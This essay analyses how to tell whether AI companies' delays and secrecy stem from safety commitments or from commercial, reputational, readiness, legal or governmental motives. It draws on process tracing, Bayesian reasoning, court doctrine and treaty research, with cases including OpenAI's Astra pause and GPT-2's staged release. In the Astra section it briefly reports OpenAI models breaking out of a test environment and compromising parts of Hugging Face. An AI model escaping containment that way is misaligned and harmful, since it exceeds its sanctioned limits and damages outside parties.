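# Why AI Companies Hold Back: Telling Commitment from Commercial, Reputational and Readiness Motives

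## What commitment-driven restraint is, and what else can explain it

Companies that build large AI models delay some of them, offer others only to a few chosen customers, and keep many technical details secret. When they explain these decisions in public, they very often give safety as the reason. It is hard for an outsider to infer a company's motive from the decision and the stated reason, because a company that fears harm and a company that is only looking after its own interests can do the same thing and explain it in the same words.

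Here, restraint means forgoing, delaying or limiting something a company could do and has some reason to do. A company that cannot yet build a model is not showing restraint by not selling it. A commitment is a promise or rule, stated before the decision, about what the company will or will not do. Restraint is commitment-driven if it would not have happened, or would have taken a different form, without the earlier commitment. This causal claim is demanding because the same behavior can have different causes. A shop might close on Sundays because its owner keeps the Sabbath or because it has no Sunday customers, and a passerby can't tell the reason from the closed sign.

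### From training to release

A company develops a model in several stages and can stop it at any of them. Engineers first train the model on a very large body of data (pre-training), then adjust its behaviour with further training, some of it based on people's ratings of its answers. Staff test the model and usually start using it themselves. Outside testers or selected customers may get access next, and general sale comes last. The middle stages can take months. Kahn (2023) reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about six months on further training of GPT-4 after pre-training.

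Very few people make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it belongs to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. The board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires approval from the board and a separate trust when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. At both companies, the executive who answers for revenue also makes or shares the final decision on safety, and there is no reason to expect that person's commercial and safety motives to be separate.

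These two documents are frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces them to September 2023. METR, a research organisation that helped to devise the idea, counted twelve companies with such a framework by December 2025. Nine of them had set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Under OpenAI's two-level framework, a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Some commitments are conditional on what other companies do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI admits the change, stays more protective than the competitor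 and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, so attributing a decision to a framework requires checking the version in force that day.

### Seven explanations for one pause

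OpenAI's treatment of a model called Astra in the summer of 2026 attracted nearly every explanation that people offer for restraint. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra and was pausing any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), judged its safeguards sufficient and said release was coming soon.

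The simplest explanation for the slowdown is that OpenAI kept an earlier commitment. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required it. If a rule is the cause, restraint should begin when the rule's condition is met, take the form the rule prescribes and end when the rule permits. The next model that meets the condition should get the same treatment, even in a financially weak quarter. The timing fits well, since OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra the night before it published. The form fits less well, because the 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development at Critical hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. It was up to OpenAI itself to decide whether those controls were the safeguards the framework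 required.

A discretionary safety judgment is a decision to hold back because of feared harm, made case by case and not required by any existing rule. Parts of the Astra episode look like this. OpenAI linked the two-week training pause to an incident in July, when other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Such restraint can address dangers that no rule anticipated, but it depends on the beliefs of whoever is in charge and can lapse when those people change their minds or leave, without anyone having to amend a written policy.

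Commercial advantage is a third possibility. Secrecy stops competitors from copying a product, and a company may get better terms from a few chosen partners than from the open market. A company with this motive should guard whatever competitors could use, harmless or not, and lose interest in guarding it once they had caught up. There is little sign of this with Astra. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring its models added roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work required. These are the company's own statements about its sacrifice, but they suggest that profit was not the immediate reason.

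The reputational motive, holding back to avoid embarrassment or to win credit for caution, is easier to suspect. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected share offerings and that several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the pause was a legitimate effort and argued that more researchers would have left without it. A company may also hold back to protect its reputation with its own employees. A company with a reputational motive should be more careful where people are watching than elsewhere. Publicity is weak evidence of this motive, since a company obeying a published rule would probably announce its restraint too.

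A company may also hold a product back because it is unreliable, unfinished or too expensive to serve. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, interpreted the August slowdown this way, writing that "Safety is the product" and that OpenAI would not last long selling unreliable products. This explanation is hard to rule out for models that act on their own, because a model that escapes from its test environment is both dangerous and difficult to sell. Similarly, one of the researchers told Kahn that the six months of work on GPT-4 made the model both safer and easier to use. A delay for readiness should end as soon as the product works, however much damage it could do. Readiness therefore does not explain well why OpenAI planned to restrict access to Astra's ability to find security flaws, since a model that excels at this already works for customers who want flaws found.

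Fear of legal exposure may explain a company's restraint better than commitment does. If so, the restraint should cover only what a court or regulator could punish, and it should vary between jurisdictions. Law and voluntary promises are now harder to separate, however. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that breaks its own promise may also break the law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations and described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go further. Restraint that the law does not explain should appear in those additional practices.

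Finally, a government may have asked the company to hold back. Such a pause would probably follow contact with officials and end with their approval. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, which suggests that the government did not order it. The government could still have influenced the decision less directly. The administration was working on a process for reviewing new models before release, with many details still unsettled, and a company may slow down because it expects officials to ask.

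### Sincere concern without a rule

A company can hold back a model for safety without a commitment requiring it to, though people who argue about these cases often treat the first two explanations as one. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude and decided not to release it. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, attributed the decision to chief executive Dario Amodei's worries about the consequences of release, including a race to build more dangerous systems. Anthropic published its first scaling policy more than a year later, so if Perrigo's account is right, the company acted on a real concern without any scaling policy requiring it to. Anthropic made the same distinction in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. It wrote in the system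 card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks, that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay in a few situations, all of which depend on what competitors are doing, and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. A promised delay would be evidence about Anthropic's promises, but a pause in those other cases would be evidence about its judgment. Executives may also follow a rule they privately think is pointless, and their restraint is then commitment-driven even though nobody involved is worried. So proving that a company was sincerely worried doesn't show whether its promises bind it.

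### Two reasons in one sentence

A company's own explanation may do little to show why it held back. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) does not disclose the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI still sold access to the model to subscribers and business customers, so it held back only information. The safety reason is still coherent, because technical details can help others build a similar system with fewer precautions.

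OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for its silence, but its wording cannot show which of them, if either, would have been sufficient alone. The company could truthfully have written the same sentence if competition alone would have kept it silent, if safety alone would have, or if only the two together were enough. A company that cared only about competition could also have written it, adding safety because it sounded better. The next paragraph of OpenAI's report doesn't settle the question. It says OpenAI planned to share further details with third parties who could advise on weighing "the competitive and safety considerations" against the scientific value of openness, but it doesn't compare the two reasons with each other.

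Evidence from outside the report is more useful because it ranks the reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn in the week of the release that competition was the main reason for keeping quiet. He said the field "is simply a competitive environment", and OpenAI hoped to stop rivals from copying its work quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason for secrecy later, as models grew more capable. His account makes it less likely that safety alone would have produced the silence of 2023, though it does not quite exclude that.

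Neither the report's sentence nor Sutskever's answer mentions an earlier rule that required the secrecy. OpenAI had in fact started out promising transparency, though by Kahn's account it had been moving away from that for years. So even on the most generous reading, OpenAI withheld the information because it judged that doing so was safer, not because an earlier commitment required it.

### Why the cause matters

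People who rely on a company's voluntary promises need to know why it held back in the past, because the reason helps predict whether it will do so again. Suppose two companies each hold back a model this year. One has an unfinished product and loses nothing by waiting, while the other has a finished product and gives up sales because its own rule forbids release. Next year both have finished products, and a competitor is about to launch. The second company's delay is some guide to what it will do now, but the first company's is not, because that company waited only when waiting suited its interests, and those have changed. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, warned Perrigo that the processes Anthropic and its competitors had set up "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

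A rule helps predict what a company will do only while the company keeps it, though, and companies write their own rules and can change them. Axios reported that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a broader promise to pause training and kept the narrower ones that depend on competitors. Axios also reported that OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework the same month it invoked the framework to slow Astra. In some years, a company with frightened executives and no rule might hold back more dependably than one that edits its rule whenever the rule becomes burdensome.

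## How evidence can separate motives that lead to the same act

When a company delays a model, nobody can rerun the decision without the company's safety rule to see whether it would have released the model. Anyone who wants to know why the company waited has to infer the reason from evidence such as memos, server bookings and the order of events. Political scientists face the same problem when they explain wars, as do courts when they decide why an employee was dismissed, and their methods apply fairly well to AI companies.

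### Four tests for a single case

Political scientists use a method called process tracing, which Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, meaning facts from within one case that help to tell competing explanations apart. Collier sets out four tests that Stephen Van Evera devised. Andrew Bennett later classified them by whether an explanation must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to establish it. The examples that follow are invented unless they name a company.

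Suppose a company postpones a model, and a researcher wants to know whether its safety rule caused the delay. The head of safety gave the executives a long presentation the week before. That makes the safety rule a slightly more believable cause, but companies also hold such presentations before launches that go ahead. This kind of evidence, called a straw in the wind, neither establishes nor eliminates an explanation, although several pieces together can strengthen the case for one.

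A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain possible. For example, a rule can't have caused a decision made before the rule existed. Anthropic's first scaling policy therefore can't explain why the company held back the first Claude, because the policy came after that decision. Passing a hoop test is much weaker evidence than failing one, since any safety rule that came before a delay passes this test, whatever really caused the delay.

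A smoking gun is evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false. One example would be meeting minutes showing that the product was finished and the servers were reserved, but executives cancelled the launch because the model had crossed a threshold in the rule. Such minutes would come close to proving that the company held back out of commitment, but their absence would be weak evidence against it, since many executives don't write down their reasons.

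A doubly decisive test establishes one explanation and eliminates all the others. Single pieces of evidence rarely do this in social science, so researchers usually combine several. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer is killed. Hoop tests clear two human suspects, which leaves the horse, even though most of the direct evidence against it is weak. An investigator could approach a delayed AI model the same way. Records of idle servers would count heavily against a shortage of computing power as the reason for the delay, and satisfied trial customers would count against the explanation that the product was unfinished. But elimination works only if the list of possible explanations is complete. An investigator who ruled out every commercial motive would still have to determine whether the company was following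 its rule or worried executives had made a discretionary judgment.

The four categories are also less firm than their names suggest. Collier notes that the surgical knife found on the dead trainer is a smoking gun if one thinks such a knife is extraordinary, but a straw in the wind if one thinks it is merely odd. Similarly, the value of an executive's email reading "we can't ship this under the policy" depends on whether executives at that company write candidly or write for the lawyers who may read their email later.

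### Putting numbers on the evidence

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, think researchers can do without the named tests, because evidence always supports an explanation to some degree and never simply passes or fails. They use Bayes' rule, which for two competing explanations A and B takes this form:

odds of A to B after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

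The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. To estimate it, an investigator asks how likely the evidence would be if A were true, then how likely it would be if B were true.

A hypothetical company delays a model by three months, either because its safety rule required the delay or because it lacked the computing power to serve the model. Capacity shortages are common, so an investigator starts by putting the odds that the rule was the cause at 1 to 3. The investigator then finds an internal memo, written well before the announcement, that cites the rule as the reason to wait. The investigator puts the chance of such a memo at 0.6 if the rule was the cause and at 0.1 if the shortage was. This gives a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the odds to 6 to 3, or 2 to 1 in favour of the rule.

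The company also said publicly that it was waiting for safety reasons. The investigator expects that statement with probability 0.95 if the rule was the cause, but also with probability 0.8 if the shortage was the cause, because safety sounds better than a lack of servers. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.19, which raises the odds only to about 2.4 to 1. The memo raised the probability that the rule was the cause from 25% to 67%, and the statement then raised it to 70%.

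The investigator counted as evidence the fact that the company said it was waiting for safety, without assuming that the statement was true. Fairfield and Charman recommend this for all testimony, because a speaker's reasons to distort the truth depend on which explanation is correct. They also insist on judging each new piece of evidence in light of the earlier ones. A second memo copied from the first, for example, should hardly change the odds, because once the first exists, the second is almost certain to exist under either explanation.

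The strength of a clue also depends on the rival explanation. If the alternative to the rule were a wish to look cautious, the company might well create a paper trail about its rule. The chance of the memo might then be 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 1.2. For this reason, Fairfield and Charman warn against testing an explanation against the mere claim that it is false. In their example, a Chilean tax reform of 2005, the right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy it had defended several times. They judged that earlier resistance about a thousand times more likely if a public appeal about inequality had changed the opposition's mind than if Chile's consensual institutions had. But they judged it only twice as likely under the public appeal explanation as under a third explanation, that the opposition's wealthy supporters no longer had much to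 lose.

Fairfield and Charman suggest measuring the weight of evidence in decibels, as is done for sound. The weight is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which gives the invented memo about 8 decibels and the public statement about 0.7. They would call evidence decisive at roughly 30 decibels, so even the memo falls far short. They object that a supposed smoking gun in one of Bennett's illustrations also falls short, since its probability was 0.2 under one explanation and 0.05 under the other, which comes to 6 decibels.

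The method's weakness is that investigators have to make up the probabilities. One who thought the memo had a 0.3 chance of existing under the shortage explanation would finish with odds of about 0.8 to 1, slightly against the rule. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge this. They also report that their full analysis of the Chilean case ran longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. They see more value in the method as a way to find out where two people disagree. Here, instead of arguing about the company's character, the two investigators could argue about how often staff at a company short of servers write memos about its safety rule, which someone might be able to find out.

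### When either motive would have been enough

The calculation so far allowed for only one cause, either the rule or the shortage, but a company can have both motives. Fairfield and Charman handle mixed motives by splitting them into mutually exclusive hypotheses, and they require the investigator to start again with new prior odds whenever a hypothesis is added.

Saying that both the rule and the shortage delayed the launch can mean either that each was a but-for cause, a factor without which the delay would not have happened, or that neither was. If the rule was too vague and the shortage too mild to stop the launch alone, but together they stopped it, each was a but-for cause. If either would have stopped it alone, the delay was overdetermined and neither was a but-for cause, because the other would still have stopped the launch. A factor can also contribute to a decision without being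 necessary for it, for instance by making the executives more confident in it.

Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 3 to 2 for the rule alone, the shortage alone and both, where "both" means that either would have been enough by itself (overdetermination). The memo and the statement are as likely under "both" as under the rule alone, because staff were taking the rule seriously in either case. The investigator then finds a server record showing spare capacity in the week of the decision. The probability of such a record is 0.5 if only the rule was at work and 0.05 if there was a real shortage, with or without the rule. The second figure is above zero because records can be misleading.

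| | Rule alone | Shortage alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| After the memo | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| After the public statement | 29% | 12% | 58% |
| After the server record | 81% | 3% | 16% |

After the memo and the statement, the investigator can be 88% confident that the rule would have been enough to cause the delay. But the chance that the delay depended on the rule is only 29%, rather than the 70% from the two-way comparison. More memos about the rule would not help much, because they are equally likely with or without a shortage. The server record helps a great deal, even though it doesn't mention the rule. An investigator who wants to show that a commitment made the difference should therefore spend much of their time investigating the other motives.

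American courts face this problem when an employer has both a lawful and an unlawful reason to get rid of someone. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Doyle, a teacher without tenure, had made obscene gestures at two students. He had also called a radio station about a memorandum on teachers' dress, and the courts treated the call as protected speech. The school board declined to rehire him, and the superintendent gave both the gestures and the call as reasons in a letter. A lower court ordered the board to take him back because the call had played a "substantial part" in the decision.

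The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. If it were enough for the call to have played a part in the decision, a teacher whom the board was going to drop anyway could protect his job by making a controversial call. The Court held that Doyle had to show that his speech was a motivating factor. The board could then escape liability by showing, on the balance of the evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the call. The justices sent the case back because they couldn't tell what the lower courts would have concluded under this test. In 1983 the Court approved a similar burden on employers in labour cases.

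This same-decision test suits AI companies well, although the school board wanted to show that a discreditable reason had made no difference, and an AI company usually wants to show that a creditable one did. It seems fair to put the burden of proof on a company that claims credit for keeping its promise, since it holds the minutes and the server records. With the invented figures, the company would fail the test if it produced only the memo and the public statement (29%), but pass if it also produced the server record (81%).

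The test also works on parts of a decision. If the shortage would have ended in March and the rule kept the model back until May, the shortage and the rule were each enough to delay the model until March, but the last two months of delay depended on the rule.

### Rules that ask for little

Companies write their own safety frameworks, which raises a problem that treaty scholars have debated for decades. In the early 1990s, several scholars observed that states mostly comply with the treaties they sign despite very little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement mattered less than people had thought. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states choose which treaties to sign, and mostly choose ones that require only modest departures from what they would have done anyway. They compared this to a school board member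 who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes. Rehearsals may be useless, or those orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

A company's record of compliance is much stronger evidence of commitment when the rule required something that the company's own product plans did not. For treaties, Downs and his co-authors proposed a measure they called depth of cooperation, the distance between what a treaty requires and what the state would have done without it. The same measure is useful for AI companies because they choose their own commitments. A company that promises to run tests it already runs, or to stop at a level of danger it doesn't expect to reach for years, can keep a perfect record without ever changing a decision.

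A dispute over one monetary treaty shows how hard it is to measure the effect of a promise. States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that accepting the article made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested whether signing had caused this, using data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. She found that the big change came about four years before signing, when the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. Once she controlled for other factors, states about to sign behaved no differently from states that had already signed. The Fund itself encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. von Stein compared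 the usual method to testing a drug by letting sick and healthy people choose whether to take it, then seeing who is healthier. After correcting statistically for the unobserved reasons why states sign, she concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain them.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract states that are willing to comply and hold them to it when they are later tempted to break it. A government might also improve its conduct early because it intends to sign, which would make the early change partly an effect of the treaty. They pointed out that von Stein's own estimate, 13 percentage points, was still substantial, and that much of the gap between 27 and 13 came from other modelling choices. With those choices held constant, correcting for selection lowered the estimate only from about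 16 points to 13. When they compared signatories with similar states that had not signed, they found an effect close to the original one.

Simmons and Hopkins seem right that screening and constraint are compatible, but von Stein's timing evidence is still a good reason not to attribute everything a company does after making a promise to the promise itself. A company that tightens its testing in the year before it publishes a framework may be preparing to keep a promise, or may be promising what it already does. A company's choice to make a demanding promise can also be informative, as a costly signal. But these scholars had some 3,100 yearly observations and still disagreed by a factor of two. For AI companies there are only about a dozen frameworks and a handful of known delays, so a statistical answer is a long way off, and researchers have to rely mainly on close study of single cases.

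### The bomb that nobody used

Probably the fullest attempt to separate a norm from self-interest as reasons for restraint concerns nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning that leaders feared retaliation. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) argued that a moral prohibition was also a necessary part of the explanation. She looked for cases in which self-interest and the norm should have led to different decisions. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in the decade after it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, when it had first a monopoly and then an overwhelming advantage, or later in Vietnam. Fear of a nuclear response from the enemy does not easily explain either case. In her later book, Tannenwald asked why American leaders did not use a small nuclear weapon on Iraqi troops in the desert in 1991, when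 it would have been militarily useful and killed few civilians, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

Besides deterrence, Tannenwald had to consider another explanation with no moral element, which attributed the non-use of nuclear weapons to a shortage of bombs or delivery vehicles, unprepared military organisations, hostile public opinion and fear of the long-term consequences. Several of these have close counterparts at an AI company that lacks servers or has an unfinished product. She set up what she called a competitive test between the norm against nuclear use and these material explanations, and applied it to American decisions about Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War. These cases gave her some variation within one country, since the United States used the bomb against Japan but not in the later wars.

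She claimed only that an explanation of non-use that left out the taboo would be incomplete, not that the taboo was the only reason or even most of the reason. She also acknowledged that it is very hard to establish why something didn't happen. The major powers fought no conventional wars against each other in this period either, so they may have been avoiding war in general rather than the bomb in particular. And she doubted that anyone could fully separate the norm from material interests, because some of the supposedly material factors may have mattered only because the norm existed. For example, a president who holds back because he expects public outrage is protecting his political interests, but the public may be outraged only because people think the weapon is wrong.

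Tannenwald's critics have mostly questioned the strength of the norm. *Atomic Aversion* reports a survey experiment in which Americans showed only a weak aversion to nuclear use, and their answers depended largely on the weapon's military usefulness. A researcher writing in Lawfare described experiments in the United States and India in which between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear strikes on targets without nuclear weapons, even when a foreign country carried them out. These results are evidence against a taboo that makes nuclear use unthinkable to ordinary people. They are weaker evidence against Tannenwald's claim about decisions, because respondents risk nothing by approving of an imaginary strike, while her evidence concerns officials with real weapons. But they make it harder to assume that presidents held back because the public would never have forgiven them.

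Bennett used Tannenwald's study to demonstrate Bayesian reasoning and gave the taboo a starting probability of 40%, with 60% for deterrence and lack of military usefulness combined. Fairfield and Charman objected that he had called the three explanations about equally plausible at first glance, which would mean a third each. The difference is small, but it favours the explanation under study. Someone investigating whether AI companies keep their promises could easily favour promises in the same way.

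### Does a company have a motive at all?

Someone could object that this inquiry treats a company as though it were a person. A release decision may involve engineers who think the model is unsafe, a finance team worried about serving costs, lawyers, and a chief executive who has heard from all of them. They may agree to wait without agreeing on why. On this view, the company has no single real motive for evidence to uncover.

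The objection is right about motives, but the but-for question doesn't require a single motive. The employer in Doyle's case was a board acting on a superintendent's recommendation, and the Supreme Court asked whether the board would have made the same decision without the radio call, not how its members felt about him. The same question can be asked about a committee of five executives that needs three votes to delay a launch. Suppose two vote for delay because of the company's rule, one because servers are short, and two vote to launch. Removing either the rule or the shortage would leave too few votes for delay, so both changed the decision, although neither motivated a majority. If all three who voted for delay had cited the rule, but each would have voted the same way because of the server shortage, the rule would not have changed the decision.

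The reply leaves unclear what exactly to take away, because an investigator can imagine either that the rule vanished the day before the meeting or that the company never adopted it. A company that has had a rule for three years may have hired people who believe in it and told customers to expect delays. If the rule vanished overnight, those people would still be at the meeting and might still vote to wait. The overnight comparison can therefore miss much of what a rule does, just as counting public outrage as a purely material cost can miss much of what a norm does. But minutes and server records can help an investigator make that comparison. To work out what the company would have been like if it had never had the rule, an investigator would have to reconstruct years of hiring and planning that never took place.

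## Documents written at the time of the decision

Minutes and server records are better evidence than most later explanations because they date from before anyone knew how the decision would turn out. Once a delay has become famous, the people involved have reason to remember it flatteringly, and many will do so sincerely. An early record also establishes the order of events, which hoop tests depend on, and it sometimes contains a prediction that an investigator can check against what the company did next.

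OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019, is a small example of how a company's account of a decision can change. When OpenAI published the largest version that November, it wrote that it had continued with its "original staged release plan". The February announcement contained no such plan, only a promise to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months. OpenAI introduced the phrase "staged release" in an update in May. "Original" may have meant the May plan, but anyone who read only the November post would think OpenAI had intended from the start to release the whole model in steps, which makes the February decision look more methodical than it was.

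### Which documents to trust

Companies write press releases early too, so a document's reliability depends on its author's incentive to mislead the intended reader as well as on its date. Judged by that incentive alone, private messages between colleagues usually deserve the most trust, followed by internal memos, leaked drafts, sworn filings and finally launch posts.

Executives who message each other about a launch usually have little to gain from misleading each other, because they have to act on what they learn. But their messages are often too short to explain much. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, he asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whether things were "directionally good or bad". She replied, "Sam this is very bad", according to evidence from a later trial reported by Fortune (2026). Her candour is hard to doubt, but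 the message doesn't show what had gone wrong or why.

People also use private messages to persuade each other. In November 2015, Altman emailed Elon Musk, whom he wanted on the board of the future OpenAI, about a bylaw he planned. It would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The email, which OpenAI (2024) later published, is good evidence that Altman thought such a bylaw would appeal to Musk, but weaker evidence that he expected it to stop a release.

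An internal memo usually gives more of the reasoning. Its writer has reason to be accurate, because colleagues will rely on it and a misleading memo about server capacity, for example, could ruin a launch. But a head of safety who wants a delay may overstate the danger, and a head of sales may overstate the lost revenue. Some writers also expect lawyers or journalists to read the memo eventually, so an investigator should be suspicious of one that repeats at length what colleagues already know, such as how much the company cares about safety, especially if it was written the day before an announcement. A memo is more believable when it contains something the company would not want published.

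Companies write draft announcements for the public, so a leaked draft, such as the one about Claude Mythos that became public before Anthropic was ready, reflects much the same incentives as the final version. Its advantage is that fewer people have polished it, and comparing it with the final version shows which reasons the company added or removed. However, a draft may contain the opinions of one employee whom everyone else overruled, and leakers choose what to leak.

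Sworn filings and testimony rank fourth, even though lying in them is a crime. They are very useful for facts that someone else can check, such as a date, and fairly useful for sums, such as a company's sworn estimate of its financial losses. They are much less useful for motives, because it is hard to prove that a person lied about why they did something. The people making these statements are also trying to win a case, usually with lawyers' help, and often describe decisions made years earlier.

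Launch posts come last because companies write them to impress customers, regulators, investors and possible recruits. They are still informative when a company admits something unflattering or makes a prediction that could prove wrong.

Outsiders see only the documents that somebody chose to keep and release, and such a selection can mislead even if every document in it is genuine. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI published Altman's 2015 email, along with other partly redacted messages, to argue that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company.

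### GPT-2, from forecast to full release

The earliest document in the record of GPT-2 is the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles published ten months before the model was announced. Clark (2018) attached the Charter to his testimony to Congress for OpenAI that April, so a dated copy exists outside the company's website. In the Charter, OpenAI said that it published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing.

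This was a forecast. OpenAI did not specify what kind of model it would withhold, how dangerous a model would have to be, or who would decide. Elsewhere in the same 2018 document, OpenAI made a conditional promise. If a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of a trigger. It therefore knew how to write a conditional promise but did not make one about publishing.

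On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, and released a version less than a tenth of the size. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others and produce spam.

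In the announcement, OpenAI quoted the Charter's forecast about publishing and described GPT-2 as "potentially representing the early beginnings" of the concerns in that forecast. Pointing out that a forecast is coming true is different from following a rule, and OpenAI didn't claim to be following one. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It didn't mention a board vote. It thanked Tasha McCauley for comments on a draft, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she had joined the board three months earlier. At least one director therefore knew about the decision in advance, but commenting on a draft blog post is much less than the formal consent that Altman had described to Musk.

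OpenAI then released the model in stages:

| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI wrote about the next step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | It would discuss the strategy again in six months |
| May | 355 million | It hoped research would give it the confidence to publish larger versions |
| August | 774 million | It planned to release the full model in a few months, unless findings or misuse changed this |
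| November | 1.5 billion | This was the final stage |

(OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Three months later, MIT Technology Review described the May announcement as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. When OpenAI released the May version of GPT-2, it also began sharing the two larger versions privately with researchers studying misuse and detection. In August, it published a technical report and some results from this work. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2-generated articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In the same post that released a larger version, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It also disclosed that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

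The August plan allowed for changes based on a research partner's findings. Before the final release, a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their ideologies. OpenAI had reasons to go ahead anyway. Readers in another Cornell survey gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But the condition was so loose that OpenAI could have released the model or withheld it and still kept to the plan.

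### Was it a publicity stunt?

The announcement brought OpenAI a great deal of attention, and people have suspected ever since that this was its purpose. OpenAI had a use for attention because it needed to raise money. By its own timeline, Musk told the company in December 2018 to raise billions of dollars a year immediately "or forget it". GPT-2 followed two months later. In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company within the nonprofit that could pay its investors a limited profit, and in July Microsoft invested a billion dollars.

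Private emails from before GPT-2 also show that OpenAI's founders thought about how results would look to outsiders. In 2016 Musk wanted an achievement big enough for "key talent around the world to sit up and take notice". In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research leader, expected the organization's funding needs to grow in step with the size of its results. These emails suggest that OpenAI had a motive to show off an impressive model, but they do little to explain why it withheld one, since releasing GPT-2 in full could also have impressed people.

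OpenAI's February post only partly fits the idea that it withheld GPT-2 purely for publicity. A company with that motive would probably make the danger sound as certain as possible and lose interest when reporters did. OpenAI did boast of text of "unprecedented quality" and end the post by inviting job applications. But it also wrote that GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water, that only about half of its samples were reasonable even on familiar topics, and that other researchers could reproduce the model, so the restriction would gain only some time. These admissions made the story less dramatic. OpenAI then did roughly what it had said it would do, returning to the subject in August and releasing the full model in November.

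The commercial and readiness motives explain the release less well. The company eventually gave away the code and the full model, which it would not have done if it wanted to keep its work from competitors. Embarrassment about an unfinished model would not have led it to release the smallest and least capable version first.

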